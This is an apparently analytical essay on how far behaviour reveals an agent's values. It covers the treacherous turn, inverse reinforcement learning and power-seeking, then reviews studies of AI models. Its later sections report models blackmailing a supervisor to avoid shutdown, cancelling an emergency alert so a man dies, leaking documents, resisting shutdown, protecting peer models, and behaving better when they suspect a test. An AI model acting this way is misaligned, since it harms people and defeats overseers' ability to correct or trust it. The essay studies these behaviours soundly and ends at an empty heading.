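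If the flood can't show that the dam's operator is cruel, because he may have had hidden reasons for it, then his good deeds can't show that he is kind either. Suppose he opened a hospital the following spring. His admirers would say that this shows his kindness, but a cruel man might open a hospital so that people would trust him with a larger dam. An outsider might be no more able to see this plan than to see the crack.

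### When good conduct proves little

Danaher finds the same reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics of Bostrom suggest testing a powerful AI in a "box", a sealed simulation of the real world, and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom replies that an AI with hostile goals might behave well in the box to get out of it, and reveal those goals only when people could no longer stop it. He calls this the *treacherous turn*. The AI might also hide its abilities by deliberately failing the harder tests. It might accept being shut down if it predicted that its designers would give its successor a goal similar to its own.

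Sceptical theists deny that seemingly pointless evil lets us infer a bad agent, or no agent, much as Bostrom denies that seemingly good conduct lets us infer a good one. Danaher argues that in both cases, a believer in a superior mind protects the belief by saying that people can understand little of that mind's plans. He thinks this leads in one of two directions, but he doesn't choose between them.

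The idea of a treacherous turn may be absurd. If an AI can hide its intelligence, then for all anyone knew in 2015, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson was already a superintelligence waiting for its chance. Danaher compares this with Hume's doubt about whether past sunrises give us any reason to expect another. Everyone can follow Hume's reasoning but ignores it. Danaher suggests that people who worry about AI give too much weight to mere possibilities.

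If the treacherous turn is instead a serious risk, people should be even more worried than Bostrom was. They should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has begun to deceive them. The benefits of AI couldn't justify continuing, because people couldn't know whether an AI that helped them now would be good for them in the long run. Danaher adds that this scepticism is easier to defend about an AI than about God. If God made everything, everything is evidence about him, whereas a few tests in an artificial box provide much less evidence about an AI.

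The comparison with the sunrise is unfair to Bostrom, because the sun doesn't rise to win our trust, while a con artist has good reason to repay the first few loans to win it. But the treacherous turn doesn't imply that people should suspect Watson. An agent can fake good conduct only if faking would serve one of its goals and it can plan well enough to do it, and there was no sign that Watson had such a goal or could plan that well. Watson could still have had hidden abilities, but the same is true of any machine, so that possibility isn't evidence about Watson in particular.

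Danaher's alternative of stopping everything also goes too far. It assumes that if an AI's behavior in a box doesn't prove it safe, no other evidence could help. People can also study how developers made the AI and what happens inside it, though Bostrom warned that an AI that knew it was being watched might adjust its thinking as well as its behavior. Developers have since run many tests for deception, and the results are better evidence than anyone had in 2015.

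### When more observations add nothing

A likelihood ratio shows exactly how far the worry about good conduct goes. For an agent that has just behaved well, the ratio is

P(good conduct | good values) ÷ P(good conduct | bad values).

If agents with good values and agents with bad values would both be certain to behave well in the test, the likelihood ratio is 1, so good behavior doesn't change the odds that an agent has good values. Repeating the test doesn't help, because 1 multiplied by itself is still 1.

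Suppose an agent with bad values reveals them in 1% of tests, independently each time, while a good agent always passes. A single pass is almost no evidence of good values, because a good agent is only about 1.01 times as likely to pass as a bad one. These ratios multiply, so 100 passes favour good values by about 2.7 to 1, and 500 passes by about 150 to 1. A long record is therefore informative even if a bad agent has only a small chance of revealing itself, provided it has that chance in every test. An agent that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is watching could pass every test.

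For the ratio to be exactly 1, an agent with bad values needs a motive to behave well, such as a wish to be released or a fear of punishment. It has to know when people might be watching, or behave well all the time in case they are. It must also understand what the observers count as bad conduct, and have enough self-control never to misbehave early. A highly capable agent is more likely to meet the last two requirements than a less capable one, so a good record may be less informative about the more capable agent. Bostrom allows for a brief period before an AI realises that deception would help it, when its conduct might still reveal its goals. Afterwards, it might hide that this period had ended.

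Observers seldom know whether an agent is this disciplined. Suppose they think an agent has a 50% chance of having good values, a 25% chance of being bad and patient, and a 25% chance of being bad and impatient. A long run of good conduct would rule out the impatient kind, raising the chance of good values to two thirds and the chance of patient bad values to one third. Further good conduct would not change either figure. In this example, good conduct is evidence of good values, but only up to a limit that depends on how common patient deceivers are.

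The man who longed to drown the village but kept the gates shut for 30 years because he feared prison was, in a small way, a patient deceiver. An operator who loved the village would have left the same record. If a doctor had told the man that he had a month to live, he would no longer have feared prison, and his neighbours would have learned more about his values in that month than in the previous 30 years. They could have learned this more safely by secretly disconnecting the gates first. But that would have worked only if he didn't suspect it, and after hiding his wish for 30 years, he might well have checked whether the gates were still connected.

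## What behaviour can reveal about values in theory

Suppose the man's neighbours knew what he would do in every situation, whether the gates were connected or disconnected, whether he was watched or unwatched, and whether he had a month or another 30 years to live. He could no longer deceive them, because they would know how he would act if he were certain nobody would find out. But computer scientists have studied this idealised case and found that complete knowledge of what an agent would do still leaves a great deal unknown about what it wants.

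A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in every situation. A *reward function* gives situations and acts numerical scores, and researchers use it to represent what an agent values. A *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour.

In this idealised case, the neighbours know the operator's entire policy, including whether he would open the gates above an empty village.

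### A perfectly rational agent

Assume first that the planner is flawless, so the agent always chooses the act that leads to the highest total reward. Researchers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 one step from now counts as 90.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) states the problem formally and works out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A constant reward, which gives every act in every situation the same score, always qualifies. Under that reward every policy is equally good, so the operator is perfectly rational whether he drowns the village or spares it. Early methods avoided this answer by looking for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which is a sensible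 preference but not one that the behaviour itself supports.

Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding 10 to all of them, doesn't change what the agent prefers, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is hotter. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a less obvious change that also leaves the best policy as it was. Take any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to each situation. Whenever the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s′*, add to its reward

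γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Each step adds to the agent's reward an amount that depends on where it arrives, and the next step subtracts the same amount, allowing for the discount. Over a whole course of action, these amounts cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting situation, which the agent's actions don't affect. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other change except rescaling is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

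Suppose that opening the dam's gates floods the village during the night and brings electricity in the morning, while keeping them shut does neither. Reward function A gives 0 for the flood and 100 for the electricity. Reward function B modifies A using a Φ that is 100 when the village is under water and 0 otherwise. This adds 0.9 × 100 = 90 to the reward when the flood begins and subtracts 100 when it ends.

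| Reward function | Reward for the flood | Reward in the morning, with electricity | Value of opening the gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| B | 90 | 0 | 90 + 0.9 × 0 = 90 |

A looks like the indifferent operator, who wants only the power, and B looks like the cruel one. But both favour opening the gates, and by the same margin.

But B is not really a cruel operator's reward function. If the turbines are broken, no electricity arrives in the morning, and B still subtracts 100 for leaving the flood. Opening the gates is then worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0 under B, as it is under A. In effect, B rewards the electricity in advance and withdraws the reward if none arrives. A cruel operator would have a third reward function, C, which gives 90 for the flood and never withdraws it. Only C gives him a reason to drown the village when the turbines are broken.

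As long as the turbines work, nobody can tell A from C by watching. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the usual assumptions about planners, this ambiguity does no harm if people use the inferred reward function only in the environment where they learned it, but they have no guarantee that it will work anywhere else. If a ministry trained a new operator on C, believing that C captured the old operator's wish for electricity, it would notice nothing wrong until the turbines failed.

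### An agent that makes mistakes

People are not flawless planners, so most methods assume something weaker. The commonest assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, which allows an agent to choose any act but makes better acts more likely. The probability of an act *a* is proportional to

exp(β*Q*(*a*)),

where *Q*(*a*) is the total reward the agent can expect after doing *a*, and β (beta) measures how reliably it picks the better act. Mistakes of this kind can help observers. A perfect agent shows only which act it prefers, whereas an agent that errs more often when less is at stake also shows how strongly it prefers one act to another.

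Observers can use the formula to infer someone's values only if they know β. Suppose an operator opens the gates on 88% of nights. The formula predicts this if β is 0.1 and opening is worth 20 more to him than keeping them shut, or if β is 0.2 and opening is worth 10 more. It also predicts 88% if β is −0.1 and opening is worth 20 *less*, because he would then tend to do what he values less. Researchers reasonably assume that β isn't negative, since hardly anyone systematically works against his own wishes, but the 88% isn't evidence for that assumption.

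In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in assumptions about how an agent plans can lead to very large errors about what it values. The standard methods tolerate some kinds of error but are highly sensitive to others, including small mistakes about the discount factor or how the environment works.

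The discount factor matters a great deal. Suppose the operator refuses to pay 10 for a repair that would prevent a flood in 30 years. If his discount factor is 0.95 a year, a loss 30 years away counts for 21% of its size, so he must value the village at less than about 47. If it is 0.90, the loss counts for only 4%, and he might value the village at anything up to about 236. An investigator whose estimate of the discount factor was off by 0.05 could therefore misjudge how much he values the village by a factor of five.

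Most methods also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that people are especially impatient about short delays. More realistic models should help. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that errors in the inferred values shrank as the model of the planner improved. But a complete model of how people's wishes lead to their behaviour would require solving much of psychology. An alternative is to infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour, instead of assuming a planner.

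### One policy and several minds

Armstrong and Mindermann studied this alternative in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and the whole environment, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy. They call such a pair *compatible*, and show that there are far too many compatible pairs to identify the agent's reward function from its policy alone.

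Suppose the dam has two gates above two different valleys, and every spring the keeper must open one of them. He always opens the gate above the valley with more people in it. This year, 40 people live in the east valley and nobody lives in the west, so he opens the east gate and they drown. He does this because he wants to save lives and wrongly believes that flood walls protect whichever valley has more people, but at least three other explanations also fit everything he does.

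| Explanation | Reward for opening the east gate | Reward for opening the west gate | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of deaths | 40 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser of lives saved | 0 | 40 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Rule-follower that values nothing | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and opens the gate above the busier valley |
| Well-meaning keeper (the truth) | 0 | 40 | Tries to pick the highest reward, but has a false belief about the walls |

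Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns the reward function into the policy. Their proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward function. The keeper's behaviour is therefore consistent with his valuing lives, deaths or postage stamps.

If behaviour rules out no reward function, a machine built to serve people's values could serve them badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The machine can't rule out, from their behaviour, that the people it serves have that reward function.

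### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor doesn't eliminate the perfect minimiser. When rival theories fit the same data, scientists usually follow this rule and prefer the simplest. One might expect it to exclude the perfect minimiser, which looks contrived because failing so consistently would take great intelligence.

They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which they write as *K*. Any compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. This takes one short extra instruction, so

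*K*(policy) ≤ *K*(any compatible pair) + a small constant.

The rule-follower is just the policy with "and values nothing" added, which takes another short instruction:

*K*(rule-follower) ≤ *K*(policy) + a small constant.

Together, these mean that no compatible explanation, including the true one, can be more than a few instructions simpler than the rule-follower. The true explanation may be far more complicated.

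The same reasoning applies to an agent that gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever its policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and picks the higher. It also applies to the agent's mirror image, which gets −1 and 0 and picks the lower. Every explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, because a programmer can reverse both the sign of the reward function and the planner. The minimiser of lives saved is the mirror image of the maximiser of deaths. The mirror image of the well-meaning keeper is a man who wants people dead and whose planning is the exact reverse of sensible. So even if the true explanation were as simple as any other, we could not use simplicity to tell whether the keeper wanted people to live or to die.

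All of this assumes a reasonable programming language. A language in which the symbol "0" stood for the true explanation of human behaviour would make that explanation the simplest, but inventing such a language would require already knowing the explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is usually much more complicated than the rule-follower. Their main reason is that human irrationality has so many details. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of those people's planners would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, so any account contains choices that the behaviour doesn't settle.

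An online post about the result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares it to a theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over the angel theory. This hardly matters in physics, because an engineer gets the same answers from either theory. But two accounts of someone's values can predict the same behaviour and still lead to very different results if a machine acts on them. One reader gave the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. An observer might infer that he doesn't really want the coffee and drinks it out of weakness. Another might reason similarly that he really wants heroin, since he would enjoy it, and is mistaken not to take it, in which case a machine that trusted this observer would bring him heroin.

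### What observers have to add

Most people would immediately say which inference is absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can do this because they use *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. At the dam, someone might assume that people seldom plan brilliantly against their own wishes, or that a keeper who weeps at the funerals did not want the deaths. Either assumption would count heavily against the maximiser of deaths or its mirror image. But neither follows from the keeper's policy alone; under the rule-follower explanation, for example, weeping at funerals is just another thing the rule prescribes.

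Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with Hume's remark that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. The comparison is helpful but a little loose, because what the keeper wants is a fact about him, not about what ought to be. The normative part is the standard of good reasoning that observers need to call one of his acts a mistake.

The paper appeared in 2018 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which published the three reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer praised its quality and originality. Another complained that it made strong claims about human irrationality without experiments on humans, and that existing methods often perform well even though they aren't guaranteed to find the true reward function. The third said that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the worst-case results. This reviewer also found no justification for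 a key assumption, that the true explanation stays complicated even for someone who already knows the policy, and wanted a limit on the size of the constants.

The complaint about experiments misses the main point, because even with the unlimited data the theorem assumes, an observer can't determine the values. Performing well is also different from finding out what somebody wants, as reward functions A and C show. The objection about complexity is more serious. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading a plausible explanation of the assumption, but that explanation wasn't a proof, and a later version of the paper labels this step a conjecture. The result about mirror images doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is more damaging for an investigator who wants to know whether the keeper is cruel.

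### How people read one another

People often judge correctly what others want. A driver who sees a pedestrian look both ways at the kerb knows that the pedestrian wants to cross. This is a fair objection to the claim that nobody can know what anybody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must rely on something besides observation and a preference for simple explanations. Because people's judgements often agree, they must rely on much the same thing.

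Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who arrives among people whose language and beliefs he doesn't know. If a man says something whenever it rains, the interpreter can take it to mean "it's raining" only if he assumes that the man usually notices the weather and says what he believes. Under Davidson's principle of *charity*, interpreters must assume that other people are mostly right about the world and mostly consistent, because otherwise they can't begin to interpret them. David Lewis, in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), extended charity to desires. He proposed interpreting a person as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want, allowing for his upbringing and evidence.

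A charitable interpreter would be right about the well-meaning keeper, concluding that he has ordinary wishes and made one understandable mistake, rather than that he plans perfectly to defeat his own aims. But charity of Lewis's kind is an awkward way to detect cruelty, because the interpreter has to look for decent desires first. The interpreter would look for a false belief behind the coherent Caligula's actions, then for a hidden good reason, and would accept that he loves cruelty only if nothing else made sense of him. A jury might want to proceed in this way, but someone deciding whether to leave Caligula in charge of a dam might not.

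Charity about desires, like Hobbes's method of looking into oneself, suits only minds built like the observer's own. Observers could still assume that a mind with a different origin is mostly right about the world, since a mind with mostly false beliefs would achieve very little. But they would have no similar reason to assume that it wants what people want.

Daniel Dennett relied less on shared humanity. Taking what he called the *intentional stance* means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Someone who describes the bear this way can guess how it will behave as the climate changes. For Dennett, if the stance predicts a thing's behaviour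 reliably and in detail, there is no deeper question about whether the thing really has beliefs and desires. But describing an agent as a maximiser of deaths leads to the same predictions as describing it as a perfect minimiser of lives saved, so predictive success can't favour either description. Dennett rules out the minimiser by assuming from the start that the agent is rational.

### Whether there is a fact to find

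If the rival explanations all predict the same behaviour, perhaps none of them is the true one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed toward a goal. They start from a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour well. A mouse that keeps moving toward the cheese in a maze scores much higher than one that wanders at random.

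They then change the maze. If it contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse does as well as one desperate for cheese. If a second mouse joins the first, each may need to guess what the other is planning, and the calculations soon become impractical. Even in the original maze, observers can describe the mouse's goal in many ways. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or by tomorrow.

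Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its internal numbers, called weights, but these programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather run realistic simulations and watch what the system does.

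The experiment is weak support for such a broad conclusion. A program's failure to find a difference in raw weights doesn't show that there isn't one, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the program's limitations might explain the failure. The argument about descriptions is better, but it often matters less than it seems to. There may be no fact about whether the cruel operator wants "people dead" or "villagers drowned", but if he would drown the next village under either description, the people living downstream don't need to choose between them. Where two descriptions lead to different predictions, as A and C do when the turbines fail, the difference is real enough. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in practice, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

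### Predicting an agent in a new environment

People affected by an agent might settle for predicting what it will do next, whatever it wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how far past behaviour makes such prediction possible. Bellot, Richens and Everitt begin with generous assumptions. The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and the agent always does what it thinks best and has correct beliefs about what its acts lead to in the familiar environment. But the observer doesn't know how the agent thinks the world works underneath, and that is enough to make the agent unpredictable.

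In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and 40% of the patients it has treated had blood pressure in a certain range. The new treatment worked for all of those patients and the old one for half of them. Doctors now want to use the system for people who take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure in that range, so the new treatment seems the obvious choice.

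But the system has never seen how the other 60% of patients would respond with their blood pressure changed. For all its experience shows, the new treatment might work for all of them or for none, and so might the old one. The success rates among people taking the second drug could therefore lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Treatment | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
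|---|---|---|
| New | 40% + 0% = 40% | 40% + 60% = 100% |
| Old | 20% + 0% = 20% | 20% + 60% = 80% |

The new treatment could be up to 80 percentage points better or up to 40 worse. Two systems that have behaved identically so far could expect opposite results from the second drug and so choose differently. An observer can rule out a choice only when its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of some alternative. If 90% of the earlier patients had been in the range, with the same pattern of results, the new treatment would have succeeded at least 90% of the time and the old one at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose the old one. In general, past behaviour is a better guide when the new situation was already common in the old environment.

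Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges further. But Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent learns that something has changed and has no idea how, an observer can't rule out any choice it might make, however much of its behaviour the observer has seen. The agent may also be pursuing a *proxy*, something that was merely correlated with the intended goal in the past. Observers can then set some limits, but only if they know how closely the proxy and the goal are linked.

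The dam's designers, who have watched the operator for 30 quiet years, are therefore least able to predict what he will do in a flood of a kind neither they nor he has seen. This holds even if they know exactly what he values, and any uncertainty about his values makes prediction harder.

### Acts that suit almost any goal

An agent's conduct before the crucial night may tell observers even less about his values than its length suggests. Much of it will consist of keeping his post and guarding the keys. Bostrom's point about intermediate aims leads us to expect this from kind and cruel operators alike, an overlap called *instrumental convergence*.

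If 95% of kind operators and 97% of cruel ones would try to keep control of the gates, the likelihood ratio is 0.97 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.02, so an observer who sees an operator do it learns almost nothing about his final values. The observer would be wrong to infer bad intentions from his attempt to keep control, or good ones from his diligence.

How far this goes depends on how widely the aims converge. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines the claim that most final goals give an agent a reason to seek power. He imagines an agent that rationally pursues final goals picked at random, by a process that favours no outcome over another. He takes power to be roughly the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including how probable it can make them.

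Tarsney proves that if one choice keeps open everything that another does and more, the random agent is more likely to take the first, more powerful option than the second. If the choice expands its possibilities in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to take it, and will accept some risk to do so. Staying alive usually counts as gaining power in this sense, because a living agent can do nothing, just as a dead one does, but can also act. Getting free information counts too, because the agent can always ignore it.

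The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that if we define power as the ability to get what one wants, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney avoids that definition, but he admits that his results apply exactly to few real choices. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option offers more power in his sense. David Thorstad has argued that earlier mathematical results about power-seeking don't support the alarming conclusions people have drawn from them. Tarsney defends only the claim that power is widely useful, not the whole argument that advanced AI will be catastrophic.

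These limits help an observer, because a choice that power doesn't settle must depend on the agent's final goals and so reveals something about them. Saving money suits almost any goal, but what a man finally spends it on shows which goal he had. An operator who could sell some of his water to either a hospital or a casino at the same price reveals more about his goals by choosing between them than by guarding his keys for a year. However, Tarsney thinks that convergence predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, how such agents behave on the way to power would reveal the least about what they would do with it.

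### What narrows the options

Observers can learn more by varying the agent's environment. For example, what the operator does on a night when the turbines are broken can show whether they want electricity or the flood. If the agent plans perfectly, observing it in enough different environments can remove all the ambiguity that matters about its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann credit this result to Amin and Singh, and Skalse and Abate describe a similar result by Cao and colleagues for agents that choose somewhat randomly.

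When an agent plans imperfectly, observing it in varied situations can rule out particular explanations of its behaviour, but never all the false ones. Suppose the investigators take the keeper to the busier valley and show him that the flood walls are gone. If he then opens the other gate every spring, he isn't a maximiser of deaths. But he might still be following a rule, now a longer one that depends on whether anyone has shown him that the walls are gone. To conclude that he values lives, the investigators have to assume that people use new information to get what they want. This is among the safest assumptions about human beings, but it is still an assumption about the keeper's planner.

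Knowing an agent's limits makes such assumptions easier to defend. If the investigators know from other evidence that the keeper could never check the walls, they don't need to guess that he was mistaken about them. If they know he can't count a crowd from the control room, they can reject any explanation that requires him to compare the two valleys by eye. A perfect minimiser needs as much skill as a perfect maximiser, so evidence that a man is tired, forgetful or poor at arithmetic makes both less likely. This evidence helps least with a highly capable agent, which has fewer limits.

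The investigators could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, three kings and two tens. Only four tens would beat her, which is very unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to lose it to Bob, in the hope of seducing him, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her decision fits both goals, even though they are opposites here.

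Suppose that Alice is a computer program and the investigators can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is *below* one half. The code makes it clear that the first version is the one that wants the money. The two programs could differ in this way even if they behaved identically in every situation, so reading the code can provide evidence that no amount of watching could.

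Reading the program works only if its labels are accurate. A variable called "chance of winning" might track the chance of losing, and the investigators would then get Alice's wishes backwards. A human brain has no labels, so they would first have to find out what each part stands for.

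## How investigators infer the motives of AI systems

Investigators can examine an AI system in ways that were impossible at the dam. They can run the system through the same situation a hundred times, then change one detail and run it again. Many systems write out their reasoning before they act, and engineers can measure what happens inside them. Even so, in several cases from 2025 and 2026, researchers agreed about what AI systems had done but disagreed about why.

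### Blackmail at an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. They gave AI models access to a fictional company's email and let them act on what they read. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts the case that drew attention. Claude 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

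Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies in the scenario. In the main comparison, the instructions also told each model to promote American industry, a goal the supervisor wanted to abandon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Either a wish to survive or a wish to protect the goal in its instructions would explain the model's threat. The researchers tested each motive by removing the other. In one version, the emails said the replacement would share the model's goal, so only the model's survival was at stake, and some models still used blackmail. In another scenario, nobody threatened to replace the model, but the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal, and models leaked secret documents to a rival firm. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals,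 most models behaved normally.

Either pressure alone could therefore be enough. But the experiment doesn't show that any of the models valued survival for its own sake. A model might treat staying in service as a means to something else, or it might continue the story as a human writer would, with a character who fights back.

In the study's most extreme scenario, an executive who plans to replace the model is stuck in a server room where heat and lack of oxygen will soon kill him. An automatic alert has gone out to the emergency services, but the model can cancel it and let him die. The ability to cancel alerts is meant for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled this alert in at least some runs. The researchers called the set-up extremely contrived and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

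Even at face value, this result isn't evidence of cruelty. The executive's death served as a means of stopping him from replacing the model, just as the drownings served the tyrant as a means of frightening the next valley. An investigator who suspected cruelty would check whether the model still cancelled the alert after the executive called off the replacement.

### Whether the models believed the story

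Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the emails in their experiment put the important facts close together, which may have pushed the models toward using all of them. The researchers had also deliberately removed most of the less harmful options. One objection is therefore that the models were following cues, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do in a real company.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider before acting whether the situation was real, to see whether recognising a test changed its behaviour. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test.

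The model blackmailed less often when it called the situation an exercise, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it had only been playing along. This fits the older worry that good conduct under observation proves little. But the researchers didn't control which runs made the model suspicious, so a more careful line of reasoning could have produced both the suspicion and the restraint. A model may also write that a situation is real without believing it.

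*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines how models interpret other invented situations. Many of its examples come from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to a president.

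They then asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most of the models found most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts that real users had written. When asked to guess the job of the person behind a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered "AI safety researcher". Smith and colleagues point out that these questions may themselves have made the models suspicious.

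A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. In the first case, "I am Qwen" may be closer to an honest mistake than to a lie. An investigator who assumed that Gemini still knew who had made it would wrongly conclude that it was deceiving people.

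These experiments show why investigators need to know what a model believed before inferring its motives, though they don't show how Claude understood the story about the affair. The distinction may not matter much to the people affected, because a model that mistook a real company for a fictional one would still send a real threat.

### Refusing to switch off

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models interfere with their own shutdown. Thorstad describes the fuller version, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. The researchers gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, and the models ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models received a warning that running the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's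 o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Either a wish to survive or a wish to finish the problems could produce this result. Thorstad finds the basic result unsurprising, since the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Schlatter and colleagues therefore added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that a shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when told that the shutdown instruction came before "literally any other instruction".

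In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers tested whether unclear instructions could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in Palisade's set-up. They read the model's reasoning and concluded that it resisted in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated clearly that complying with the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

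According to Thorstad, the researchers also told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to use the same command. None resisted, even when the researchers explained that they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. This explanation makes the test much more informative because it gives an agent that badly wants to survive a stronger reason to resist.

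| Explanation | If the instructions clearly put shutdown first | If the model also learns that it will be wiped |
|---|---|---|
| Strong wish to survive | Resists | Resists, perhaps more |
| Strong wish to finish the task | Resists | Resists |
| Weak wish of either kind, which instructions can override | Complies | Complies |
| Confusion about which instruction counts | Complies | Complies |

The results count heavily against the first two explanations, at least for the models DeepMind tested, but they don't distinguish between the last two. A model that noticed that staying on would be useful, but gave more weight to a clear order, would behave exactly like a model that was simply confused.

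A member of the Palisade team replied publicly that the two groups disagreed less than people thought. The researcher agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general motive to survive. But the researcher also thought that nobody should be satisfied with the existing explanations, because showing that a behaviour can occur reveals little about the motives behind it or how training shaped them.

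Other people in the same online discussion distinguished two reasons a model might resist shutdown. It might resist only because shutdown would stop its current task, or it might have learned in training to preserve itself whenever it can. DeepMind's results fit the first reason well and give little support to the second, though they don't rule it out. A one-week project published on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, found the same pattern in another OpenAI model, o4-mini, which stopped resisting when the instructions were clearer.

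Thorstad adds that the models in Palisade's experiment were not about to cause any significant harm, that the study covered a single task, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model out of 13. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the experiment. But a model that obeys only a perfectly worded order would still be a concern, because people who need to stop it in an emergency may have no time to choose their words.

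Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which University of California researchers observed models protecting other models, which they called "peer preservation". A wish for its own survival would not explain why a model does this. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the way people protect those they love or feel for, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents or something resembling solidarity with other AI systems. Models protected their peers more often when they knew that the scenario contained other models. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because under any of them a model has to know about its peers before it can protect them.

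### What the Hugging Face agents were after

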